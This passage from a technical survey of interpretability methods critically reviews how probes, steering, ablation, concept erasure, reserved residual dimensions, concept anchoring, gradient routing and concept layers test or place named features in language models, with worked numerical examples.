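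Training can also change how a model uses information that remains readable from its activations. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-410M's predictions with the overall frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. The predictions matched those frequencies most closely at training step 256 and less closely afterward, but token frequency remained about as easy to read from the activations.

### What successful steering shows

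The usual way to test whether a model uses a direction d is steering, which adds a multiple of d to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αd. The result counts against the direction if increasing α does not change the output as expected from the feature's name, or if random vectors of the same length produce the expected change just as well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a clear success supports only a limited conclusion. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not settle questions at a higher one. For a model that sometimes refuses requests, an associational question is whether certain activations go along with refusals. An interventional question is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question concerns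 a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request if its activation had been different.

Steering shows that the output varies with α, so the vector can control refusal. It does not show that the model has a refusal variable, meaning a quantity that the model computes itself and uses to determine whether it refuses. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or increase refusals through a shortcut that the model's normal computation does not use, such as making every request look dangerous. Other vectors might also work equally well.

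Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect transfers to other kinds of text, whether it is specific, and whether interventions combine with the rest of the computation as the proposed variable would. Interchange interventions help with this because they insert values that the model computed on other inputs.

A developer who only wants fewer harmful answers may not care whether the handle is an internal variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. This reply is strongest when a model will face prompts unlike those in the test. They also found, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though that figure depends partly on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

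### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Steering can also fail for reasons that have little to do with whether the model represents the feature. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) studied these reasons with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini completed a set of sentence openings, once expressing the concept and once neutrally. The concept's expression is the total probability that the model under study gives to tokens that occurred only in the completions expressing the concept.

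A small step v in the activation changes the score of each token i by some amount Δzᵢ. Its probability then changes by about

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − average Δz)

because a token gains probability only if its score rises more than average. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between Δz and r, where rᵢ is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

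change in expression ≈ σ(Δz) × σ(r) × corr(r, Δz)

with every token weighted by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity measures how strongly the step affects the output. The output was sensitive to few directions at any one activation. The median effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes.

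Responsiveness depends on the context, not the direction. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%. Strong steering might overcome low responsiveness, but it usually makes the text less fluent. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability gained went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. The same pattern held for random directions.

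Alignment measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others. The best direction for a concept varied greatly between contexts. A direction computed for one context kept less than 10% of its alignment in another in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

Shafran and Geva then steered with difference-in-means directions on 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding the concept's direction suppressed the concept.

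One test adds a direction for green at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and measures the probability of "green" as the next word. The final position had the highest capacity, but alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect of steering was 3.2 times larger at the earlier word.

They used the capacity result to build *causal probes*:

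1. For each concept and layer, find the directions to which the current and next seven outputs are most sensitive on average, and keep the top 128.
2. Train an ordinary logistic probe on the labels.
3. After every training step, project the probe's weights back onto the space spanned by those 128 directions.

The probe can then use only directions that affect the output. Its median steering score was higher than an ordinary probe's by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama, and by 29% overall. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, evidently because ordinary probes gain a little accuracy from directions that the later layers largely don't use. Causal probes often steered only about as well as difference in means, which takes much less computation, so their practical benefit is smaller than it appears from the comparison with ordinary probes.

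Researchers should therefore test steering in many contexts, including some where the concept could plausibly come up, because a failure in a single context may be due to low responsiveness. The token lists are a crude measure of expression, since they include any word that happened to be missing from about 300 neutral completions. The steering scores for causal probes don't have this weakness, because a language model judged the generated text.

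### Ablation and the completeness test

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding it. For a direction w of length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

so that the score w·h′ is always zero. If performance on a task drops, researchers often conclude that the model needed the feature, and if it does not drop, that the model did not need it. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the feature.

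The earlier example of legal texts shows how this assumption can fail. The vector b = (½, −½, ½) read law perfectly. Its squared length is ¾, so removing it from the court ruling's activation gives

(1, 2, 3) − (1 ÷ ¾) × (½, −½, ½) = (⅓, 2⅔, 2⅓)

The score with b is now zero, but the first number is ⅓ for both legal texts and 0 for the other two, so a new probe that uses only this number separates them perfectly. Removing a = (1, 0, 1), the direction along which the model encodes law, would have erased law completely, but it would also have changed the formality direction from (0, 1, 1) to (−½, 1, ½).

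The completeness test checks whether the feature can also be read from outside the direction. A researcher removes the direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what is left and tests it on new texts. If the new probe can detect the feature, the direction was not the only place to read it.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran this check on small models trained for tasks such as parity, which involves tracking whether the bits so far contain an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. For a Mamba model trained on parity, for example, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after refitting.

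Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison. On parity and a second task that tracks permutations, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%, so the models did need these representations. In many cases the procedure reached its limit of 100 out of 128 directions before a new probe fell to chance, so some linear information remained.

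A new probe can still detect a feature that has been weakened. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks some directions without setting any to zero. A newly trained probe had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% both before and after filtering, because larger weights could offset the shrinking.

LEACE, a concept erasure method, changes activations as little as possible on average while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this property is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the eraser. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept.

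### Amnesic probing

Erasure can directly test whether a model uses what a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, accuracy was about 94%, because BERT could see the words in this version of the test.

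| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe predicted phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

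Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For part of speech, this fully restored accuracy, which suggests that losing that property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. The test also measures only how the erasure affects later computation, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

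### Separate circuits for encoding and generation

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the computations behind a probe's score. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features. It then traces which of these features contributed to the score. Tracing the score of the next token in the same way gives a second circuit for the same prompt. Palit and colleagues removed the features that appeared in only one circuit, or in both, and obtained these results for Gemma-2-2B:

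| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Across four concepts, removing the features specific to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases but had almost no effect on the concept's score. Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use separate circuits. This would explain how a direction can detect toxicity while having little effect on the next word.

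However, the separation is only partial. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score even more than removing those specific to the probe. How the features were selected also favours finding a separation, because a feature counts as specific to the probe only if the tracing did not link it to the next token, though it might still affect later words. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on its score.

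### Concept Energy during training

Wang and colleagues use the name Concept Energy for their measure of how sensitive the next-token loss is to a concept's directions. It is based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. If π is the share of the squared gradient that lies in a concept's k directions, out of d dimensions in total, then

engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

Concept Energy = engagement for the real labels − engagement for a control task

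If a concept's directions make up 1% of the dimensions but contain 4% of the squared gradient, engagement is 2. With a control engagement of 1, Concept Energy is 1.

Across the 19 checkpoints described earlier, Concept Energy first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. This suggests that the loss tends to become sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read. But the order held for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model when the first peak was replaced by the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss can become sensitive to a concept's directions again long after a probe first reads the concept well.

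For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy peaked around step 357, close to the steepest rise in selectivity at step 297, but the model's grammar improved fastest around step 1,414. A probe that detects agreement at step 500 would therefore be little evidence that the model gets it right. Concept Energy does not show this either. As Wang and colleagues stress, it measures the geometry of the loss, not whether the model relies on the concept.

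### Reading what a direction means

A direction can pass numerical tests under a misleading name, so researchers can also check which texts it responds to and which tokens it promotes. They find the promoted tokens by taking the dot product of the direction with each vocabulary item's output vector and listing the highest results. For a direction named "law", these might include "court" and "plaintiff". They can also collect the texts on which the direction scores highest. A person or a language model then judges whether the name fits, ideally by using it to predict which new texts will score high. Unrelated tokens or poor predictions are evidence against the name.

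This kind of reading exposed several problems in the probes that Palit and colleagues studied. The most informative transcoder feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seemed to detect the type of text. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the data put cities in the wrong country.

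The list of promoted tokens does not reflect any of the computation in later layers, so it can be misleading for directions in early layers. The highest-scoring texts may also be unrepresentative of the rest. Plausible descriptions are easy to find, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated ratings of such descriptions can be high even for random structure. Judges should therefore also rate random directions, without knowing which ones are random.

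### Which test each claim needs

| Claim | Test it needs | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction detects the feature | AUROC on held-out and shifted texts | AUROC near 0.5, or a large fall on shifted texts |
| The probe did more than memorise labels | Control task | Selectivity near zero |
| The direction can control the output | Steering in many contexts, compared with random directions | No expected change, or random directions work as well |
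| The model needs the feature | Erasure until fresh probes fail, compared with random subspaces | No more damage than from random subspaces |
| The feature has no other readable copy | Fresh probe after removing the direction | The fresh probe succeeds |
| The name fits | Blind judgements of promoted tokens and high-scoring texts | Judges cannot predict the scores, or rate random directions as highly |
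| The direction carries little else | Measures of leakage | The score also reveals other properties |
| The direction is an internal variable for the feature | Interchange interventions on varied inputs | Swapped values do not have the effect that the name predicts |

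## Writing named features into chosen places in the residual stream

A developer who can train a model's weights can choose where the model writes a feature, such as the first number in the residual stream. It is harder to tell whether the model also reads the feature from that place and whether it stores copies of it elsewhere.

Choosing a feature's place in advance predates its use in language models. In 2020, Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening for image classifiers. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each dimension of a layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Concept whitening replaces this with a step that also removes correlations between dimensions. Rotating the resulting activations leaves their means, variances and correlations unchanged, so training can choose a rotation that aligns each axis with example images of one concept. According to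 *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025), concept whitening makes individual layers interpretable without hurting performance, but it needs a set of examples for every concept.

### Sixteen reserved dimensions in Phi-3-Mini

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, tried nearly the simplest version of this in a language model. They took Phi-3-Mini, an open Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each feature got one to four neighbouring dimensions as a flag. These dimensions should hold a fixed positive value when the model's text requires the feature and zero otherwise. The other 3,056 dimensions remained free, and the model gained no new parameters.

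Other language models wrote the training data, 50,000 texts totaling about 100 million tokens. For each text, the writing model received a random subset of the five features and had to write something that required knowledge of them, whether or not it mentioned them. A text about the world's most popular domestic pet therefore has the label "dogs" even if that word never appears.

Training had two stages:

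1. Overwrite the 16 dimensions with the correct values at every layer while training on next-token prediction. The model gets the labels for free and can learn to use them.
2. Stop supplying the values, and add a position loss that trains the model to write them itself.

The position loss is a mean squared error over the layers and the reserved dimensions:

L_position = average of (h − target)²

If a dogs dimension should be 2 and the model writes 1.5, that dimension contributes 0.25 before averaging. Ye and Cui applied the loss after both the attention and the MLP of all 32 layers, but only on tokens of the assistant's reply. The full objective is

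L = L_next-token + λ × L_position

where λ grows during training. All 3.8 billion parameters could change.

After training, the flags seemed to come on in the right places from layer 5 onwards. For the question "Where should I take my dog hiking?", the dogs and animals dimensions rose once the model reached the word "dog", and the others stayed near zero. This happened even though the training loss did not cover user messages. The first few layers wrote the flags poorly, probably because they had not yet computed what the text was about. The evidence is pictures of a few activations, with no accuracy or AUROC, so it is hard to know how well the flags detect their features.

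To test control, Ye and Cui overwrote the flags at every layer while the model generated text. They published eight completions:

| Prompt | Forced on | Forced off | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a funny story | none | none | An inventor translates the language of birds |
| Tell me a funny story | animals, dogs | none | A dog called Rover hides the dog toys |
| Tell me a funny story | animals | dogs | An owl tells a story about a squirrel |
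| Tell me a funny story | programming, animals, dogs | none | A dog learns to code |
| What's your favorite animal? | none | none | Dogs |
| What's your favorite animal? | food | animals | Cooking |
| What's your favorite animal? | programming | animals | Recursion |
| What's your favorite animal? | animals, dogs | none | Dogs |

The replies about cooking and recursion are striking because the flags overrode a direct question about animals. The last row shows little, since the model chose dogs anyway. Eight examples are still weak evidence without a success rate or a comparison with random changes, especially compared with AxBench, which scored steering on 500 concepts.

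To test completeness, Ye and Cui trained linear probes on layer 10 of the original model, using all 3,072 dimensions, and on the new model, using only the 3,056 dimensions outside the flags. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Feature | Original model, all dimensions | New model, outside the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
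| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (control) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Outside the flags, accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the five features but by only 1.6 points for finance, so general damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the drop. But much of the information can still be read outside the flags. A probe without access to the programming flag still detects programming 93.2% of the time.

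### Did the model come to rely on the flags unprompted?

Ye and Cui argue that nothing in the training required the model to use the flags, and that it did so because a second copy of a feature wastes dimensions. They conclude that a model will come to rely on any feature that is reliably present in a fixed place.

Stage one is a problem for this argument because the labels describe a whole text and the model sees them from the start. The prompt "Tell me a funny story" doesn't indicate that the story will be about a dog who codes, but the supplied flags do. A model that reads the flags can predict the rest of the story better, so the next-token loss rewards reading them directly, just as it would reward reading a topic tag at the top of every document. The stated aim of the two-stage design is to "first build dependence, then transfer responsibility."

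The steering test also overwrites the same dimensions at every layer, as stage one did during training. Its success shows that the model still responds to supplied flags after stage two, but is weaker evidence that the model relies on the flags it writes itself. One could test this reliance by setting the flags to zero on ordinary text and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

The most useful missing experiment is a run without stage one. If flags trained with the position loss alone could still steer the model, that would support the efficiency argument. The probe results are inconclusive because supplying correct flags in stage one makes it less useful for the model to compute the same features elsewhere. A developer who only wants a working switch may not care, since they can include stage one.

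Adding the flags also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity (lower is better) on the WikiText-2 dataset rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64, and 12.22 with 128. At about three dimensions per feature, 128 would be enough for 40 features, far fewer than people might want to name. Perplexity rose much more between 16 and 64 dimensions than between 64 and 128, so it doesn't increase by a fixed amount per dimension. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning on synthetic text.

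### Pulling a concept towards a chosen direction

The flags in Phi-3-Mini needed a label for every feature on every text. Fraser and Wielopolski's Sparse Concept Anchoring needs labels on fewer than 0.1% of training examples. It rescales each activation z to length 1, so only its direction matters, and adds several terms to the loss. Below, v is the unit vector in the direction chosen for the concept.

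| Term | Penalty | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | labelled examples | Pulls the concept towards v |
| Subspace | sum of zᵢ² outside the chosen dimensions | labelled examples | Keeps the concept within those dimensions |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, z·v) | all examples | Pushes activations away from v |
| Anti-subspace | sum of zᵢ² inside the chosen dimensions | all examples | Clears those dimensions |
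| Separation | average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples | all examples | Stops activations from clustering |

The subspace term suits features that form a circle, such as hue. The separation term mostly affects near-duplicates because of its high power. Two activations with a dot product of 0.99 contribute 0.37, but two with a dot product of 0.9 contribute less than 0.0001.

The attraction and repulsion terms conflict on labelled examples, so their weights change during training. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well. When a dimension must be exclusive to one concept, repulsion starts strong to clear the space, then fades while the anchor pulls the concept in.

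They tested the method on tiny autoencoders, which encode a colour's red, green and blue values as four or five numbers and then rebuild the colour. The concept was red, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0) as its anchor. Training drew 96,064 examples, with repeats, from a grid of 512 colours, and about 83 of the examples were labelled "red". The labels were deliberately noisy. Pure red got the label only 8% of the time, and similar colours occasionally got it too.

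With red in a known place, one can suppress it by ablating v, which subtracts (z·v)v from each activation. Suppose that an orange has the activation (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). Its dot product with v is 0.8, so the result is

(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0, 0)

A perfectly anchored red, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), while a colour at (0, 0, 1, 0) does not change. If the decoder outputs middle grey when it receives only zeros, the mean squared error on red is

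((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) ÷ 3 = 0.25

For other colours, the error should grow roughly with the square of the dot product, so this orange should get about 0.8² = 64% of the error on red. The side effects are therefore predictable in advance, at least if the decoder is close to linear.

The results matched the prediction well. In the four-number model that Fraser and Wielopolski selected, suppression raised the error on red from 0 to 0.284 and left the error on lime and purple at 0. Each colour's error closely followed the square of its similarity to red (R² = 0.99).

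Permanent removal was more difficult. The researchers zeroed the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. The network then rescales whatever remains to length 1, so red should end up pointing in an arbitrary direction. Red's error reached 0.33, about the 1/3 expected for a random colour, but cyan's also rose, to 0.34.

Cyan, the opposite of red, evidently lay on the negative side of the same axis. Suppression spared cyan because its detailed formula acts only on activations whose dot product with v is positive, whereas removing the weights deletes both sides of the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained five-number models with anti-anchor and anti-subspace terms, which keep other colours off the axis.

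| Increase in error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, weights removed | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion, weights removed | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The values 0.25 and 1/3 are predictions that depend on how the decoder handles unusual inputs. The original description calls them "theoretical bounds", which is misleading because the measured errors of 0.284 and 0.343 exceed them.

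For each design, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 models, and the table shows the most selective of those with the best trade-offs. Suppression barely depended on which model they chose, with an R² of 0.95 ± 0.02 across runs. Weight removal was less reliable, at 0.86 ± 0.15. *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* (Fraser, 2026) reports that this variation disappears if one decides in advance what a deleted colour should turn into.

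The method also worked for a concept with two dimensions. When Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two dimensions, the hues formed a colour wheel there. Removing both dimensions damaged all four vivid colours they list and left black, grey and white intact.

It is easier to keep a feature in its chosen place in an autoencoder this small, because everything the decoder receives about a colour passes through four or five numbers, which leaves little room for a second copy of red. A transformer has more room for copies, since it has many more dimensions, many positions, and attention to move information between them.

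### Anchoring red in a transformer

Fraser has since applied the method to a small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, which learns to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" with 216 colours. The model receives only arbitrary tokens, yet linear probes can recover each colour's red, green and blue values from its activations. Without anchoring, colours are nearly perpendicular to every axis of the residual stream, so there should be room to place one concept on an axis.

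The labels apply to whole lines and do not mark which token is red. This imitates labels that people could realistically collect for ordinary text, such as whether a paragraph contains a lie. Only about 0.12% of the training lines have the label. Pure red accounts for 31% of these lines, and the ten reddest colours account for 85%.

Fraser began with the anchor term alone, averaged over all positions. Red moved to the anchor, but the other colours moved towards it too. In lines that began with red, the second colour and the plus and equals signs also moved towards the anchor. This makes sense because the loss pulls every position in a labelled line towards the anchor and doesn't penalise other activations that end up there. A detector based on this direction would give raised scores to colours that aren't red.

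Adding the anti-subspace term largely separated the colours again. Restricting the pull to the first colour in each equation worked even better, but this requires knowing where the concept is, which nobody would know for every example in ordinary text.

The solution was to let the loss choose the position. If ℓᵢ = 1 − z·v is the anchor loss at position i, and there are n positions, one can replace the average with a soft minimum based on a function called mellowmax:

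pooled loss = −(1/ω) × log[(e^(−ωℓ₁) + … + e^(−ωℓₙ)) ÷ n]

Positions already close to the anchor then receive most of the pull, and a larger ω concentrates it more. Suppose one of five tokens has a loss of 0.2 and the other four have a loss of 1. A plain average gives each token 20% of the pull, while ω = 5 gives the closest token 93%.

With this change, most of the alignment appeared at the first colour. When either colour in an equation could trigger the label, the pull picked out the red one in each case, about as selectively as when the loss was given the right position. Alignment also fell gradually as colours became less red, but only the softest pooling produced this pattern in every run. Task accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's.

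In a final round of experiments, the anchor term worked with a constant weight, and training needed only half as many epochs. The repulsion weight still had to change over time, because a constant weight with the same total strength lost the gradual relationship between redness and alignment.

These results show that a few imprecise labels can place a feature where a developer wants it in a transformer, but not that the model uses it there. Fraser wrote in August 2026 that interventions on the anchored concept were still untested, and had posted no results on them by mid-November. Such tests are needed because the model could write red along the anchor but compute its answers from a copy in the other 63 dimensions. Attention might also carry information about red to later positions before an intervention suppresses the feature.

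The planned tests would address at least part of this. One would anchor an operation, such as addition, and then suppress it. Another would check whether suppression can stop the model from completing an equation while leaving it able to judge whether a finished equation is true. Fraser argues that Sparse Concept Anchoring is the only training-time method whose side effects one can bound in advance from the geometry. So far, the evidence for this comes only from the colour autoencoders.

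### Masking gradients instead of adding a loss

Gradient routing also chooses where a model learns something, but it leaves the loss unchanged. During training, the prediction error produces gradients, which pass backwards through the layers and determine how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients for chosen data. If g is the gradient that reaches an activation, and m is a list of ones and zeros, the earlier computation receives

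m₁g₁, m₂g₂, m₃g₃, …

instead of g. The model computes its predictions as usual, so the mask affects only what it learns from them.

In the experiment closest to the methods above, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they zeroed the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every residual stream dimension except the first. In those layers, that prediction could update only the weights that write to the first dimension.

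They then compared this dimension with the output vector of each token. "California" was the closest match, followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. The top 300 also included Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with Kenya, London and Honda. To steer the model, they subtracted 30 from the dimension after layer 10. Four of five steered samples mentioned California, compared with none of five unsteered samples. The remaining steered sample was about the nervous system.

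Cloud and colleagues take the related tokens as a good sign, because the dimension had captured more than the single token used for routing. This breadth helps when removing a capability with incomplete labels, but is less welcome when the direction should represent only the named feature. The dimension seems to represent something closer to "American states and other places", so a monitor for California based on it might well respond to Oregon.

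They call the broader effect absorption. Once the chosen region contains a useful feature, that feature also improves predictions on related unlabeled text. This reduces the remaining error, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the feature again. This explanation is similar to the efficiency argument for the flags in Phi-3-Mini, but it has more direct experimental support.

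In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first half and digits 5–9 to the second, and penalised large values. They then trained a fresh decoder on the second half alone, which amounts to a completeness test. Its error was 0.08 on digits 5–9 but 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which its output was almost constant. With the same penalties but no routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups.

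Another experiment tested routing when only some of the relevant stories had labels. The researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those about trees and forests. They routed words typical of these stories to extra neurons and later deleted the neurons. This removed more of that knowledge than training a new model without the labelled stories. A new model would still learn about trees from the unlabelled stories, whereas routing had drawn much of that learning into the extra neurons. However, the routed model performed worse on the other stories.

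The method could be imprecise in larger models. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the immediate damage was not selective. They then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The results also depended heavily on which tokens, regions and mask values they chose.

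Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improve on this with selective gradient masking. Blocking the gradient at an activation also changes the gradients that reach earlier weights, and it still lets some weights change that should stay untouched. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally, then discards the updates to every weight outside the reserved part. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the researchers switch off the reserved part so that the model learns to work without it.

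Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. When some Spanish stories lacked labels, switching off the reserved part removed Spanish more thoroughly than gradient routing or data filtering did, but it reduced English performance more than filtering. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as model size grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

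A second model, with 254 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Masking gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it needed about 6% more compute to learn that other knowledge. The removal was also fairly durable. Relearning biology to the original level took 92 million tokens after either masking or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model by disrupting its activations.

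*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, which applies a similar approach to a larger model with 800 million parameters. GRAM combines selective updates with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Knowledge removed with GRAM is also harder to restore through malicious fine-tuning than knowledge removed from a finished model.

Except for the California experiment, the language-model results concern groups of weights, not single directions in the residual stream. Working with groups of weights is probably enough to delete a capability. To monitor a named feature, someone would still have to turn the activity of the reserved neurons into a score and test whether it detects the feature. Cloud and colleagues suggest using localised modules in this way to control access to a capability.

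### Learning to predict another model's concepts

Labels need not come from people. CoCoMix, which Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, introduced, takes them from a sparse autoencoder trained on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A new model learns to predict these concepts along with the next token:

1. For each position in the training text, find the SAE concepts that most influence GPT-2's prediction of the correct next token.
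2. Train a linear layer in the new model to predict which concepts these are from its own activation.
3. Compress the strongest predictions into a single vector.
4. Insert this vector into the sequence after the token's activation, so that the later layers can attend to it.

The training objective adds a concept loss, which is the average cross-entropy for the selected concepts, to the next-token loss.

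Concept labels evidently do not have to make a model worse at prediction. In training runs of up to 200 billion tokens, a 1.38-billion-parameter model trained with CoCoMix matched ordinary training while using 21.5% fewer tokens. Compute fell by less, if at all, because the inserted vectors double the number of positions the later layers process. Concepts from GPT-2 also helped a model more than ten times its size.

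Tack and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately in a 69-million-parameter model. Training the model to predict concepts without inserting them improved its text predictions only modestly, and inserting the extra vectors without this concept loss also had little effect. Combining the two improved predictions most. This fits the suspicion about stage one in Phi-3-Mini that a model benefits more from a concept if training also gives it a way to read the concept back. Inserting the vector as a separate position worked better than adding it to the activation.

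The evidence for tracking named features is much weaker. The steering results are a handful of examples. In one, strengthening a concept for website addresses made the model complete a sentence about buying tickets with "website, Ticketmaster.com". Any problems with the SAE's directions and their names also carry over to the concepts. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) moves further from named features by having a model learn its own vocabulary of discrete concepts from its hidden states.

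CoCoMix does not force the model to use the concepts it predicts. The ordinary activations continue to the later layers alongside the inserted vectors. In the 386-million-parameter version, 5.8% of the predicted concepts had almost no weight in the layer that compresses them. Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, instead computes every output from a layer of concepts.

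## Passing predictions through a layer of named concepts

Concept layers come from classification, where a short list of concepts can cover most of the information needed for a prediction. They are much harder to apply to a model that has to predict any possible word.

### The concept bottleneck model

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model. It first converts an input x into a list of concept values c, then predicts the answer y from those values alone:

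x → c → y

Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares the concept values c with human labels, and the prediction loss compares the prediction y with the correct answer. If the last step is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of concept values, so people can see how much each concept contributed and correct a wrong value by hand.

Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews using the concepts "good food", with a weight of 2, and "overpriced", with a weight of −3. A review that contains both concepts gets a score of 2 − 3 = −1, so the model classifies it as negative. Setting "overpriced" to zero raises the score to 2, which changes the classification to positive.

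The two losses can conflict when both train the whole network, because the prediction loss can push the concept values to carry useful information that the concept labels don't contain. This problem is called leakage. Koh and colleagues could avoid this pressure by training the last step on the true concept labels instead of the predicted values, because the prediction loss then never reaches the part of the network that computes the concepts.

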